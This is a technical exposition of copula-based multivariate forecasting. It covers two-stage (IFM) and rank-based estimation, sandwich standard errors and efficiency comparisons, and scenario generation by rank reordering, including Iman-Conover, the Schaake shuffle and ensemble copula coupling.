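$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\begin{pmatrix}\partial\log f_1(y_{1t};\alpha_1)/\partial\alpha_1\\ \vdots\\ \partial\log f_d(y_{dt};\alpha_d)/\partial\alpha_d\\ \partial\log c(u_{1t},\dots,u_{dt};\theta)/\partial\theta\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad u_{it}=F_i(y_{it};\alpha_i).$$

*Parameter estimation for pair-copula constructions* (Hobæk Haff, 2013) compares this system with the one for full maximum likelihood. The last row is the same in both. In the other rows, full maximum likelihood adds the derivative of log *c* with respect to α<sub>i</sub>. The two-stage method ignores the information in this term.

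Patton (2012), in *Copula Methods for Forecasting Multivariate Time Series*, notes that fitting the marginals one by one requires that no parameter appear in more than one of them. A single neural network that forecasts every series violates this condition. The forecaster can still fit the whole network first, by maximising ℓ<sub>M</sub>, and then fit the copula.

### Standard errors that include the first stage

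Let *A* be the expected matrix of derivatives of the stacked system, with the sign reversed, and let *B* be the covariance matrix of the terms being summed. The estimates then have the limiting covariance

$$V=A^{-1}BA^{-\top},$$

divided by *n*. Statisticians call this the sandwich or Godambe covariance. For an ordinary likelihood with a correct model, *A* equals *B* and the formula reduces to *A*⁻¹. The IFM equations come from several different likelihoods, so this shortcut fails. For IFM the two matrices are

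$$A=\begin{pmatrix}J_\alpha&0\\ I_{\alpha\theta}^{\top}&I_\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}K_\alpha&0\\0&I_\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

*J*<sub>α</sub> is the curvature of the marginal log-likelihoods, with one block for each marginal. *K*<sub>α</sub> is the covariance of their gradients, which has entries outside those blocks because the quantities depend on each other. *I*<sub>θ</sub> is the curvature of the copula term, and *I*<sub>αθ</sub> measures how much the equation for θ shifts when α changes. *A* has a zero in its upper right corner because the marginal equations do not contain θ. The zeros in *B* arise because one quantity, taken alone, carries no information about dependence. Multiplying out gives the covariance of the copula parameters:

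$$V_\theta=I_\theta^{-1}+I_\theta^{-1}I_{\alpha\theta}^{\top}\big(J_\alpha^{-1}K_\alpha J_\alpha^{-1}\big)I_{\alpha\theta}I_\theta^{-1}.$$

If the marginals were known, the covariance would be *I*<sub>θ</sub>⁻¹. The remaining term is the covariance of the marginal estimates, in brackets, propagated to θ. Hobæk Haff shows that the formula for full maximum likelihood differs only in the brackets, which contain that method's own covariance for α. The difference in efficiency therefore comes entirely from how precisely each method estimates the marginals.

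The normal distribution provides a check. For two normal quantities with unknown means and standard deviations,

$$I_\theta^{-1}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2},\qquad V_\theta=\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2}+\frac{\rho^2(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2}=(1-\rho^2)^2,$$

which is the textbook variance of a sample correlation, again before dividing by *n*. In this case IFM and full maximum likelihood give identical estimates. The first stage produces the sample means and standard deviations, which are also the joint maximum-likelihood estimates. The standardised values then have a mean square of exactly 1. If *r* is their sample correlation, setting the derivative of ℓ<sub>C</sub> to zero gives

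$$\rho(1-\rho^2)-2\rho+(1+\rho^2)\,r=(1+\rho^2)(r-\rho)=0,$$

and the solution is ρ = *r*. Hobæk Haff (2010), in the report version of *Parameter estimation for pair-copula constructions*, makes the same comparison for three normal variables.

A common mistake is to use the standard errors that optimisation software reports for the second stage. These usually come from the inverse curvature of the function being maximised, here *I*<sub>θ</sub>⁻¹. Patton warns against them because they treat α̂ as if it were the true α. According to the formulas, with a correlation of 0.6 and 200 observations, the reported standard error would be 0.039 instead of 0.045, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true correlation about 91% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure would be about 85%.

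Joe and Xu propose the jackknife, which avoids the matrix algebra. The statistician leaves out one observation, repeats both stages, and does this for each observation in turn. If θ̂<sub>(−t)</sub> is the estimate without observation *t* and θ̄ is the average of these estimates, the covariance of θ̂ is approximately

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_{(-t)}-\bar\theta\big)\big(\hat\theta_{(-t)}-\bar\theta\big)^{\top}.$$

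Repeating only the second stage would reproduce the naive formula's error. The jackknife also works for functions of the parameters, such as the standard deviation of a total.

Leaving out one observation at a time assumes that the observations are independent. Error vectors from neighbouring forecast origins are not independent, because they share target hours. For time series, Patton suggests a block bootstrap, which draws blocks of consecutive dates at random until the new sample is as long as the original, then repeats both estimation stages. After about 1,000 repetitions, the quantiles of the estimates give the confidence interval. For forecasts 43 hours ahead, the blocks should cover at least several days.

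All these results assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the record grows. Estimating a matrix of 903 correlations from an effective sample of 200 is far from that situation, so the formulas are more reliable for one correlation than for a whole matrix.

### How much efficiency the two stages lose

If the model is correct, no two-stage estimator can be more accurate than full maximum likelihood in large samples. *Asymptotic efficiency of the two-stage estimation method for copula-based models* (Joe, 2005) compares the two using relative efficiency, the limiting variance of full maximum likelihood divided by that of the two-stage estimator. An efficiency of 0.95 means that the two-stage estimator needs about 5% more data for the same accuracy.

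Joe worked out two limiting cases to find how efficiency changes with dependence. At independence, the copula density is 1 whatever the PITs are, so ℓ<sub>C</sub> contains no information about the marginals and IFM loses no efficiency. At the opposite limit, perfect positive dependence, every quantity is an increasing function of every other. Joe found that IFM sometimes estimates the marginal parameters as efficiently as full maximum likelihood there too. For example, if two quantities are exponential, perfect dependence makes one a fixed multiple of the other. The ratio of their sample averages then equals the true ratio of their means, so the joint likelihood can't improve the estimates.

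Between these limits, the loss depends on the model. Hobæk Haff calculated efficiencies for three quantities with exponential marginals. Gumbel copulas, which make simultaneous high values more likely than a Gaussian copula does, connect quantity 1 to 2 and quantity 2 to 3. A third Gumbel copula describes the dependence between 1 and 3 once 2 is known. The table gives the strength of dependence as Kendall's τ and includes the rank-based estimator discussed below.

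| τ of pairs 1–2 and 2–3 | τ of pair 1–3, given 2 | IFM, pair 1–2 | IFM, pair 1–3 given 2 | Ranks, pair 1–2 | Ranks, pair 1–3 given 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.955 |
| 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.846 | 0.990 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.896 | 0.950 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.912 | 0.814 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.825 | 0.951 |

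The lowest IFM efficiency across all nine cases is 0.932, which means IFM needs about 7% more data to match the precision of full maximum likelihood. A τ of 0.67 is strong dependence, equivalent to a latent correlation of 0.87 in a Gaussian copula. Hobæk Haff concludes from these and earlier studies, including Joe's, that the loss stays small unless dependence is extreme. Efficiency is therefore a weak argument against IFM for forecasters. Errors at neighbouring hours can have a correlation of 0.9, but a 7% loss matters less than most of the choices in the previous section, such as how to fill in the tails.

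### Ranks in place of marginal models

In 1995 Genest, Ghoudi and Rivest proposed an estimator that needs no marginal model for the second stage. Hobæk Haff describes it as maximising ℓ<sub>C</sub> over θ with rescaled ranks, like those in the previous section, in place of the values *F*<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>it</sub>; α<sub>i</sub>). This works for any parametric copula. Observations of 12, 3, 50 and 7 become 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and would do so even if the 50 were 5,000.

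The limiting covariance again has two parts, *I*<sub>θ</sub>⁻¹ and a term added because the marginals are unknown. In the exponential example, the efficiency of the rank estimator falls as low as 0.814, at which point it needs 23% more data than full maximum likelihood for the same precision. IFM does better there because it uses the fact that the marginals are exponential, so it has only one unknown parameter to estimate for each.

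For the Gaussian copula, the rank estimator has a limiting variance of (1 − ρ²)², the same as the ordinary correlation of two normal quantities whose standard deviations are unknown. No estimator that works for every continuous marginal can do better. A forecaster with a Gaussian copula therefore has little reason to assume a marginal family just to estimate *R*.

The original theory assumes independent observations, so time series need an extra step. Patton fits a model for the mean and volatility of each series, divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, and ranks the results. The estimation errors in the mean and volatility parameters then do not affect the limiting variance of θ̂. This holds only if the copula is constant and the standardised errors are ranked rather than given a parametric distribution. Under these conditions, a simple bootstrap gives standard errors by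 drawing whole vectors of standardised errors with replacement, ranking them again, and re-estimating θ.

### When the marginals are wrong

A wrong assumption spreads furthest under full maximum likelihood, because one optimisation fits all the parameters. A badly chosen copula can distort the marginals, and vice versa. Under IFM, a wrong copula leaves the marginals untouched, because the first stage does not use it. This is an advantage for a forecasting service, whose published marginal forecasts should not change when someone revises the dependence model. Wrong marginals still affect the copula under IFM, but fitting the copula to ranks removes that effect too. Hobæk Haff adds that using ranks does not protect against choosing the wrong copula.

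The two lognormal quantities from earlier have a latent correlation of 0.6 and an ordinary correlation of 0.48. If someone wrongly fits normal marginals to them, IFM and full maximum likelihood give the same estimate, which converges to 0.48 as the record grows. The rank estimator converges to the latent correlation of 0.6.

The correlation of 0.6 describes the outcomes correctly, but it may not be better for drawing scenarios. If the scenarios use the same wrong normal marginals, a correlation of 0.48 reproduces the variance of the total exactly, while 0.6 makes its standard deviation 4% too large. An estimate that includes some of the marginal error may therefore work better with those marginals. This only helps with variances, and the normal marginals would still give negative values to quantities that cannot be negative. As before, it is better to correct the marginals first.

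A forecaster who receives finished marginal forecasts faces the same problem in the form of miscalibration. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 but the forecasts are too narrow, so that the normal scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the 90% intervals contain only 83% of outcomes. The mean square of the scores is then 1.44 and their mean product is 0.864. The equation for the maximum of ℓ<sub>C</sub> becomes

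$$\rho(1-\rho^2)-2(1.44)\rho+0.864\,(1+\rho^2)=0,$$

and its solution is 0.51. The Pearson correlation of the scores is still 0.6, because it divides by their standard deviations. The scores in the wind-farm data had the opposite fault, a standard deviation of about 0.95, which would turn a correlation of 0.6 into 0.63. The simple correlation is therefore safer here than an exact maximisation of the copula likelihood, which relies on the scores having variance 1.

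Bayesian statisticians have developed a compromise between trusting the marginals and ignoring them. A conventional posterior lets information pass freely between all parts of a model, while a *cut* posterior stops it from passing between a suspect part and the rest. With *d* marginals there are 2<sup>d</sup> ways to choose which to cut, or 1,024 for ten series. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* replaces this yes-or-no choice with adjustable degrees of influence, chosen by numerical optimisation. It applies the method to the dependence between stock-market volatility and bond yields.

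### Marginals that change at every origin

So far each quantity has had one marginal distribution, with parameters to estimate from repeated observations. A forecasting system issues a new distribution at every origin. The log-likelihood still splits in the same way, with *f*<sub>it</sub> and *F*<sub>it</sub> in place of *f*<sub>i</sub> and *F*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\ell=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\log f_{it}(y_{it})+\sum_{t}\log c(u_{1t},\dots,u_{dt};\theta),\qquad u_{it}=F_{it}(y_{it}).$$

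The copula parameters depend on the data only through the PITs. If an outside supplier provides the forecasts, the first stage is already done and the forecaster only has to maximise the second sum.

The theorem behind this is Patton's conditional version of Sklar's theorem. Let 𝓕<sub>t</sub> be the information available at origin *t*. Then

$$F(y\mid\mathcal F_t)=C\big(F_1(y_1\mid\mathcal F_t),\dots,F_d(y_d\mid\mathcal F_t)\mid\mathcal F_t\big).$$

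The same 𝓕<sub>t</sub> appears in every marginal and in the copula. The earlier warning about marginals that use different information follows from this.

Suppose again that two sites share a weather signal and have independent local noise, all with variance 1, but now only site A's forecast uses the signal. A's normal score then reflects only its local noise, so the two sites' scores are uncorrelated and the fitted copula is the independence copula. On a day when the signal is 2, the joint forecast gives the total a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Given the signal, the correct mean is 4 and the correct standard deviation is 1.41. The joint forecast therefore gives a 12% chance that the total exceeds 4, when the correct chance is 50%.

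The PITs do not reveal this problem, because they are uniform at each site and uncorrelated between sites. Even the PITs of the total are uniform over many days. A regression of B's normal scores on the signal would detect it, because the two have a correlation of 0.71. Patton runs a check of this kind on daily returns of two American stock indices, one of large firms and one of small. Adding five past returns of the other index to each model gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.34, so there was little sign that either model lacked relevant information from the other index.

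The marginal models can meet the condition while using different inputs, as long as the inputs each model omits would not change its forecast. For example, a temperature forecast based only on past temperatures meets the condition if past electricity demand would not improve it.

### The assumption of a constant copula

The theorem allows the copula to change with 𝓕<sub>t</sub>, but most applications assume that it stays constant. Without some restriction, each origin would have its own θ and only one vector of PITs from which to estimate it. Neither calibrating the marginals nor removing changes in means and variances guarantees that the copula is constant.

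Patton tests the assumption on the two indices, using data from 1995 to 2011. The rolling rank correlation of their standardised errors was about 0.6 to 0.7 in the early years and rose to about 0.9 in the 2008–09 crisis. A test for a break on 8 January 2009 gave a p-value of 0.045. But there was no independent reason to choose that date, and a test that searched for the most likely date gave 0.269. Another test regresses the product of the two PITs on an average of its own recent values, which should have no predictive power if the dependence is constant. The average did have predictive power when it covered five or ten days, but not when it covered one. Patton concludes that the dependence changes gradually. This supports using a model that evolves, such as the running average used for wind power, rather than one that breaks at a single date.

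If the copula varies over time, a constant estimate converges to some kind of average over the period. That average may be adequate for long-run risk but wrong in a crisis, when accuracy matters most. With a time-varying copula, errors in the mean and volatility models also no longer drop out of the variance of rank-based estimates.

### Keeping old PITs or recomputing them

A forecaster who regularly re-estimates the marginal models must decide which PITs to use. They can keep each PIT as computed from the forecast issued before the outcome, or refit the models to all the data and recompute every past PIT with the latest parameters.

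Keeping the original PITs ties the copula to the errors the system made, and every PIT is out of sample. Recomputing them uses the best available parameters, even for the early years, when estimates were poor. If the process being forecast is stable, both approaches estimate the same copula. *Vine Copula VAR* (Ng and Tao, 2026) compares them for one-step-ahead forecasts from a vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable is a linear function of the recent values of all the variables. The shocks are normal with constant variances. A *vine*, which is a copula built from two-variable copulas, connects them. The pairs are either Gaussian or Clayton, and Clayton pairs have stronger dependence when both variables are low.

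Keeping PITs gives early data more weight because each observation enters the regression for the next forecast and every regression after that. Its share in a regression on *m* observations is proportional to 1/*m*, so by the end of a record of length *T*, observation *s* has a total weight of about ln(*T*/*s*). In a record of 1,000, observation 200 has a weight of 1.6, observation 500 has 0.7 and observation 900 has 0.1. With recomputed PITs, every observation has a weight of 1. The average weight is 1 in both cases, but the average squared weight tends to 2 with kept PITs, so they are more exposed to chance errors in early data.

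Ng and Tao prove that the limiting covariance with kept PITs equals the covariance with recomputed PITs plus a positive semidefinite matrix. No copula parameter, and no probability calculated from the model, becomes more precise by keeping the PITs. The addition affects only the copula parameters, since the current marginal estimates are the same under both options. For two variables and a Gaussian copula, the variance of the estimated correlation rises by

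$$\frac{\rho^2(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

This equals the amount the first stage added in the bivariate normal example above, so keeping the PITs doubles the contribution from estimating the marginals. The table gives standard errors for a record of 200, computed from the limiting formulas.

| Latent correlation | Marginals known | PITs recomputed | PITs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
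| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The difference has little effect on the forecasts themselves. Ng and Tao consider the probability that two variables both fall below their averages. At a correlation of 0.5, keeping the PITs raises the variance of the estimated correlation by 20%, but this increase accounts for only 2.67% of the variance of the estimated probability when current conditions are average. The share falls to 1.00% when conditions are unusual enough to triple the influence of the regression coefficients' errors. At a correlation of −0.5, the shares in these two cases are 6.07% and 2.67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current marginal forecasts, which are the same under both options. Ng and Tao also find only a small loss of accuracy in simulations.

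The theorem assumes a stable, correctly specified model with few parameters relative to the data. Recomputing the PITs is slightly better under those conditions, but many forecasting systems don't meet them. Refitting a flexible machine-learning model to all past data brings back the earlier problem of errors that look too small. Official statistics are revised, so a refit may also use figures that nobody had at the time. Forecasters who buy their marginals cannot refit. Kept PITs are the better default because they are only slightly worse even when the theorem's conditions hold.

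A forecaster who stores the PITs should also store the normal scores. In standard double precision, a normal score above about 8.3 gives a PIT that rounds to exactly 1, and the score can't be recovered from it. Ng and Tao's standard errors also require the regression inputs for each date and the latest marginal estimates.

### Neural inference for margins

Financial forecasters often re-estimate their models every day on a moving window of data, which is slow if they want a full Bayesian posterior each time. Fynn and colleagues speed this up by training neural networks to carry out both stages. Each marginal is a GARCH(1,1) model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. A Gaussian or t copula connects the series. If **y**<sub>(i)</sub> is the history of series *i* and *y* is the full data set, they define the two-stage posterior as

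$$p(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d,\theta\mid y):=p(\theta\mid y,\hat\alpha_1,\dots,\hat\alpha_d)\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(\alpha_i\mid \mathbf y_{(i)}).$$

The product is a Bayesian form of Joe and Xu's first stage, in which the posterior for each marginal depends only on its own series. The remaining factor is the second stage, with point estimates of the marginal parameters inserted. The networks learn to map a window of data to an approximation of these posteriors. Training takes a lot of computation but happens once for each model specification, after which the networks approximate the posteriors for a new window almost instantly. In comparisons, they were much faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method for posteriors, and about as accurate. Because the input has a fixed length, the method suits moving windows but does not directly apply to a growing record.

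Neural IFM has the same weakness as the naive standard errors. As written, its posterior for θ depends on a single value of each α̂<sub>i</sub> and ignores the uncertainty about that value. In the bivariate normal example, that omission makes the standard error 14% too small at a correlation of 0.6. Drawing several values of α from the first-stage posteriors and repeating the second stage for each would account for this uncertainty, and should take little extra computation once the networks are trained.

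## Rank reordering and what it costs

Scenarios drawn directly from a Gaussian copula match the marginal forecasts only on average. With 50 scenarios, for example, the mean of a quantity's values typically misses the forecast mean by about 0.14 standard deviations. Nixtla, a forecasting-software company whose library simulates joint paths, tells users to expect this noise and says it should shrink as the number of paths grows.

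Rank reordering removes the noise at any number of scenarios. The forecaster takes *n* fixed values from each marginal forecast, usually equally spaced quantiles, and decides only which values go together in a scenario. Let *q*<sub>i</sub>(1) ≤ … ≤ *q*<sub>i</sub>(*n*) be the sorted values for quantity *i*, and let *r*<sub>si</sub> be the rank that quantity *i* should have in scenario *s*. Then

$$y_{si}=q_i(r_{si}).$$

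Each column of ranks contains every number from 1 to *n* once, so each fixed value appears in exactly one scenario.

### Five scenarios by hand

Suppose the fixed values are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 for one quantity and 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10 for another, and their ranks across the five scenarios are (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3, 5). In the first scenario, the first quantity takes its third-smallest value, 5, and the second takes its second-smallest, 3.

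| Scenario | Ranks | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 12, 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 7, 10 | 17 |

The means are still 6 and 4.8, as they would be for any of the 120 possible pairings, but the spread of the total depends on the pairing. Here the totals run from 3 to 18. They would run from 3 to 22 if both columns were in the same order, and from 9 to 13 if the columns were in opposite orders.

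The scenarios have the same Spearman correlation as the chosen ranks, 0.8. Their Pearson correlation is lower, 0.60, because it also depends on the spacing of the values.

### Ranks with a chosen correlation

The oldest of the four common sources of ranks comes from nuclear safety. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, needed correlated inputs for a computer model of a waste repository, where the time before groundwater reaches the waste depends on the properties of the surrounding rock. They published the method in a journal in 1982, and it now carries their names. It has four steps:

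1. Fill each column of a matrix *M* with the same *n* scores in random order, one column per quantity.
2. Compute the correlation matrix *T* of the columns, and find the Cholesky factors *Q* of *T* and *P* of the target matrix *C*.
3. Compute *M*\* = *M*(*PQ*⁻¹)ᵀ, whose columns have exactly the correlations in *C*.
4. Rearrange each quantity's fixed values so that their ranks match those in the corresponding column of *M*\*.

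The factor *Q*⁻¹ removes correlations that arise by chance in the random orders. In Iman and Conover's example with 15 rows, two columns that should have been uncorrelated had a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.5, and the correction reduced it to zero.

The final ranks still meet the target only approximately, because the values in the columns of *M*\* have the target correlations, but step 4 uses only their order. Over 100 repetitions with a target of 0.75, the average rank correlation was 0.724 with 15 rows and 0.743 with 100 rows. For the repository model, with 15 inputs and 100 rows, the largest error among the 105 correlations was 0.036. For a closer match, Iman and Conover suggest generating several rank matrices and keeping the best.

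Ordinary correlations can miss their targets by more. The example in *The Iman-Conover Method*, a page of documentation for the aggregate software, reorders 20 draws from each of four lognormal distributions. Correlations with targets of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 came out as 0.85, 0.26 and 0.19. Most of the gap comes from having only 20 draws per distribution. The skewness of the lognormal explains little of it, since a latent correlation of 0.40 between the pair with the 0.40 target would give an ordinary correlation of 0.39 in a large sample.

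The choice of scores in step 1 also affects the joint distribution. The 1980 report uses the integers from 1 to *n*, which do not produce a Gaussian copula. Normal scores, Φ⁻¹(*k*/(*n* + 1)), approximate one. The aggregate documentation compares normal, exponential and uniform scores for two quantities with identical marginals and an achieved correlation of about 0.64 in each case. Both the joint distribution and the distribution of the total look quite different across the three.

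A simpler way to get the ranks is to draw *n* vectors of normal scores with correlation matrix *R*, as in direct sampling, and use only their ranks. This skips the Iman–Conover correction for chance correlations, so the correlations vary more from one scenario set to the next. With a latent correlation of 0.6 and 50 scenarios, the correlation in a single set has a standard deviation of about 0.09. But the correction has to invert *Q*, which requires more scenarios than quantities. Ranking latent draws has no such limit, so it is the practical choice for hundreds of sites and hours.

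### Convergence of the total

Reordering is mostly useful if it gives the right distribution for totals and similar quantities. The 1982 paper supported this with simulations of one function of four variables. A proof came from Mainik (2015), in *Risk aggregation with empirical margins*, who studies the estimated distribution function of the total,

$$G_n^*(t)=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{d}y_{si}\le t\Big\},$$

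when the ranks come from *n* independent draws from the copula. This is the method of latent Gaussian draws, without the Iman–Conover correction.

The largest error of *G*\*<sub>n</sub> over all *t* tends to zero if the copula has a density and, for each quantity, the distribution of the fixed values converges uniformly to the true marginal. Equally spaced quantiles of the true marginal always meet the second condition. A Gaussian copula has a density exactly when *R* is not singular, so the theorem excludes matrices estimated from fewer forecast origins than there are quantities.

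Mainik also gives conditions under which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so that four times as many scenarios halve it. The marginals must converge at least that fast, and the copula must meet two further requirements:

- Consider all combinations of PITs that give a particular total. The copula's probability in a narrow band around them must be at most proportional to the width of the band, uniformly over all totals.
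- The copula density must not grow too quickly towards the edges of the unit cube.

Every copula with a bounded density meets both requirements, including the independence copula in any number of dimensions. A correlated Gaussian copula has an unbounded density, and Mainik verifies the requirements for it only in two dimensions. There, the full rate holds for ρ ≥ 0, and for ρ < 0 the proven bound is larger by a factor of √(log *n*). For a Gaussian copula over the 24 hours of a day, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence, but the rate of convergence is unproven.

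The results extend to any function that never decreases when one of the quantities increases, such as the daily peak. They also cover the difference between two quantities, because changing the sign of one turns the difference into a total and ρ into −ρ. They do not cover the largest hourly ramp in a day, because a higher value at noon makes the ramp into noon larger and the ramp out of it smaller.

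There is no central limit theorem for the reordered total, so there is no formula for its standard error. The fixed values turn the smooth boundary between smaller and larger totals into a staircase, and the set of possible staircases is too large for the usual proofs. Direct sampling has the same problem if it uses empirical marginals. With exact quantile functions, direct draws are independent, and an estimated probability *p* has standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Repeating the reordering with new ranks gives an estimate of its error.

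### Ranks from past observations

*The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method that takes its ranks from the historical record and needs no correlation matrix. The forecaster picks *n* past dates, for example the same calendar date in *n* different years, and ranks each quantity's observations across them. Scenario *s* gets the ranks of date *s*. Every quantity must use the same dates, so that each scenario follows a weather pattern that occurred. The shuffle can therefore reproduce a front that reaches one site two hours after another, which the separable matrix for sites and hours described earlier cannot.

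However, the record describes observations instead of forecast errors, so the shuffle has the same drawback as estimating *R* from the raw series.

Ordinary weather is also a poor template for unusual weather. Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues, in *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach*, show a rainfall forecast for a Californian river basin issued on 9 January 2010. It predicted almost no rain for 66 hours, followed by amounts well above normal. The templates were the same date in the previous 11 years, when rainfall was typical of January. The shuffle imposed the order of moderate rainfalls on near-zero amounts and then on very large ones, and Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues doubt that the results were physically realistic. Clark and colleagues proposed using dates with similar weather because of this weakness.

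Scheuerer and colleagues choose dates whose observations, taken together, have marginal distributions close to the forecast ones. They begin with 5,460 candidates, 91 days around the forecast date in each of 60 years. Temperature forecasts narrow these down to about 500. For rainfall they measure the mismatch at each place and time by

$$D=\int\big(F_H(x)-F(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

where *F*<sub>H</sub> is the distribution of the observations on the chosen dates and *F* is the forecast. They add up *D* over all places and times, then repeatedly drop the dates whose removal reduces the sum most, until 60 remain.

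The table shows the skill of forecasts of three-day rainfall totals for the Russian River basin in January, averaged over horizons up to 15 days. A skill of 0 means no improvement on the long-run distribution, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

| | 11 scenarios | 60 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Same calendar date in other years | 0.245 | 0.261 |
| Dates chosen to match the forecast | 0.268 | 0.287 |

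Eleven well-chosen dates did slightly better than 60 ordinary ones. Selecting dates carefully made little difference for temperature, and its advantage for rainfall faded beyond a lead time of about a week, when the forecast approaches the long-run distribution and all dates are about equally relevant.

### Ties and zeros

Dry days have no natural order. If it rains on 30% of days at a site, about 35 of 50 historical values are zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Comparative Evaluation of Three Schaake Shuffle Schemes* that the usual practice of ranking these zeros at random weakens the correlations. As an extreme case, suppose two sites have always had identical rainfall, and today's forecast gives both a 100% chance of rain. The 15 wet dates receive matching ranks at both sites, but the 35 dry dates are in a separate random order at each. The expected Spearman correlation between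 the two sites is then 0.66 instead of 1.

The random ranks look like noise on a map. Scheuerer and Hamill, in *Generating Calibrated Ensembles of Physically Realistic, High-Resolution Precipitation Forecast Fields*, reorder forecasts on a 2.5-kilometre grid using 11 historical rain maps. Areas that were dry in one historical map became speckled patches of rain. In another area, the same map had a trace of rain while nearly all the others had none, so the trace had the highest rank and the shuffle turned it into as much as 70 mm.

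Choosing wetter dates for wet forecasts reduces the number of ties. One of Scheuerer and Hamill's new methods abandons ranks and instead multiplies the historical rain amounts by an adjustment that makes them match the calibrated forecast for each coarse grid cell, which keeps the shape of the historical rain areas. Latent Gaussian ranks avoid the problem because normal scores never tie. Only ties in the template cause damage. Repeated zeros among the fixed forecast values are harmless because swapping one zero for another changes nothing.

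### Ranks from a raw ensemble

Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The ensemble often has the wrong mean or spread at each place, but its runs contain physically plausible patterns across places, hours and variables. *Ensemble copula coupling* (ECC), which Schefzik and colleagues developed into a general framework, corrects each marginal separately and then reorders the corrected values to match the ranks in the raw ensemble. The run with the heaviest raw rainfall at a site still has the heaviest rainfall there, with a corrected amount.

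ECC suits problems that are far too large for a correlation matrix. Five weather variables on a grid of 500 by 500 boxes, at ten heights and 72 horizons, make 900 million quantities, and ECC only needs to sort the ensemble values for each one. Its ranks also reflect today's weather, unlike those of the ordinary Schaake shuffle. However, ECC assumes that the model gets the dependence right. Schefzik and colleagues recommend checking this assumption. In one example, the ensemble's pattern of air pressure across three German cities closely resembled the pattern in the previous month's observations.

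The raw ensemble also limits the number of scenarios, to 50 for the European ensemble and 11 for the American one in these studies. Scheuerer and colleagues tried to get around this by reordering six batches of 11 random draws, using the same ranks each time. The resulting 66 scenarios improved temperature forecasts slightly, but were often worse for rainfall than 11 fixed quantiles, especially in the dry Californian summer. Extra scenarios do not help much if they repeat the same 11 rank patterns and reintroduce sampling noise into the marginals.

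ECC works badly when calibration greatly widens the ensemble. Suppose 20 members are evenly spread over 0.5 m/s of wind speed, and calibration stretches them over 6 m/s. A member that rises seven places in the order from one hour to the next gains about 0.2 m/s relative to the others before calibration and 2.2 m/s after it. Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, found this effect in wind forecasts for seven stations in and around Germany. The fastest fluctuations in the ECC scenarios were about twice as large as in the observed winds.

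Their remedy, *dual ensemble copula coupling*, combines the raw ranks with the correlation of past errors:

1. Apply ordinary ECC, and subtract each raw member from its calibrated version. The differences *c* are the corrections that calibration made to that member, hour by hour.
2. Estimate the correlation matrix *R*<sub>e</sub> of past errors between hours, and compute the adjusted corrections *R*<sub>e</sub><sup>1/2</sup>*c*, where *R*<sub>e</sub><sup>1/2</sup> is the symmetric matrix square root.
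3. Add the adjusted corrections to the raw members.
4. Rank the results, and use these ranks to reorder the original calibrated values.

For two forecast hours with an error correlation of 0.8, the square root of the correlation matrix has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 elsewhere. It turns corrections of +2 and −2 m/s into +0.9 and −0.9 m/s, and corrections of +2 and +2 m/s into +2.7 m/s each. Step 2 therefore shrinks corrections that jump between hours and enlarges those that persist, which makes the paths smoother. Step 4 uses the same calibrated values as ECC, so the marginals stay the same.

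If past errors are uncorrelated, or calibration shifts all members by the same amount, the dual version gives the same scenarios as ordinary ECC. It performed at least as well in all of Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' comparisons, but these covered only three months. Like a pooled correlation matrix, it assumes that the dependence in past errors still holds today. To support this assumption, they show that the correlation between errors one hour apart stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 throughout, which is weak evidence for other seasons.

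### Short tails and dependent scenarios

Reordering preserves the fixed values exactly, but a few fixed values describe a distribution only roughly. Ten quantiles at the levels 5%, 15%, …, 95% contain nothing beyond the 95th percentile. Scheuerer and colleagues use levels of the form (*k* − ½)/*n* because they give the best expected score for a single marginal. Schefzik and colleagues prefer *k*/(*n* + 1), which makes the outcome equally likely to fall into each of the *n* + 1 gaps between and beyond the scenarios if the forecast is calibrated. These levels reduce the spread more. The table shows the highest level and the resulting standard deviation for a forecast whose true standard deviation is 1.

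| Scenarios | Highest level, (*k* − ½)/*n* | Standard deviation | Highest level, *k*/(*n* + 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0% | 0.94 | 90.9% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 0.97 | 95.2% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.0% | 0.99 | 98.0% | 0.93 |

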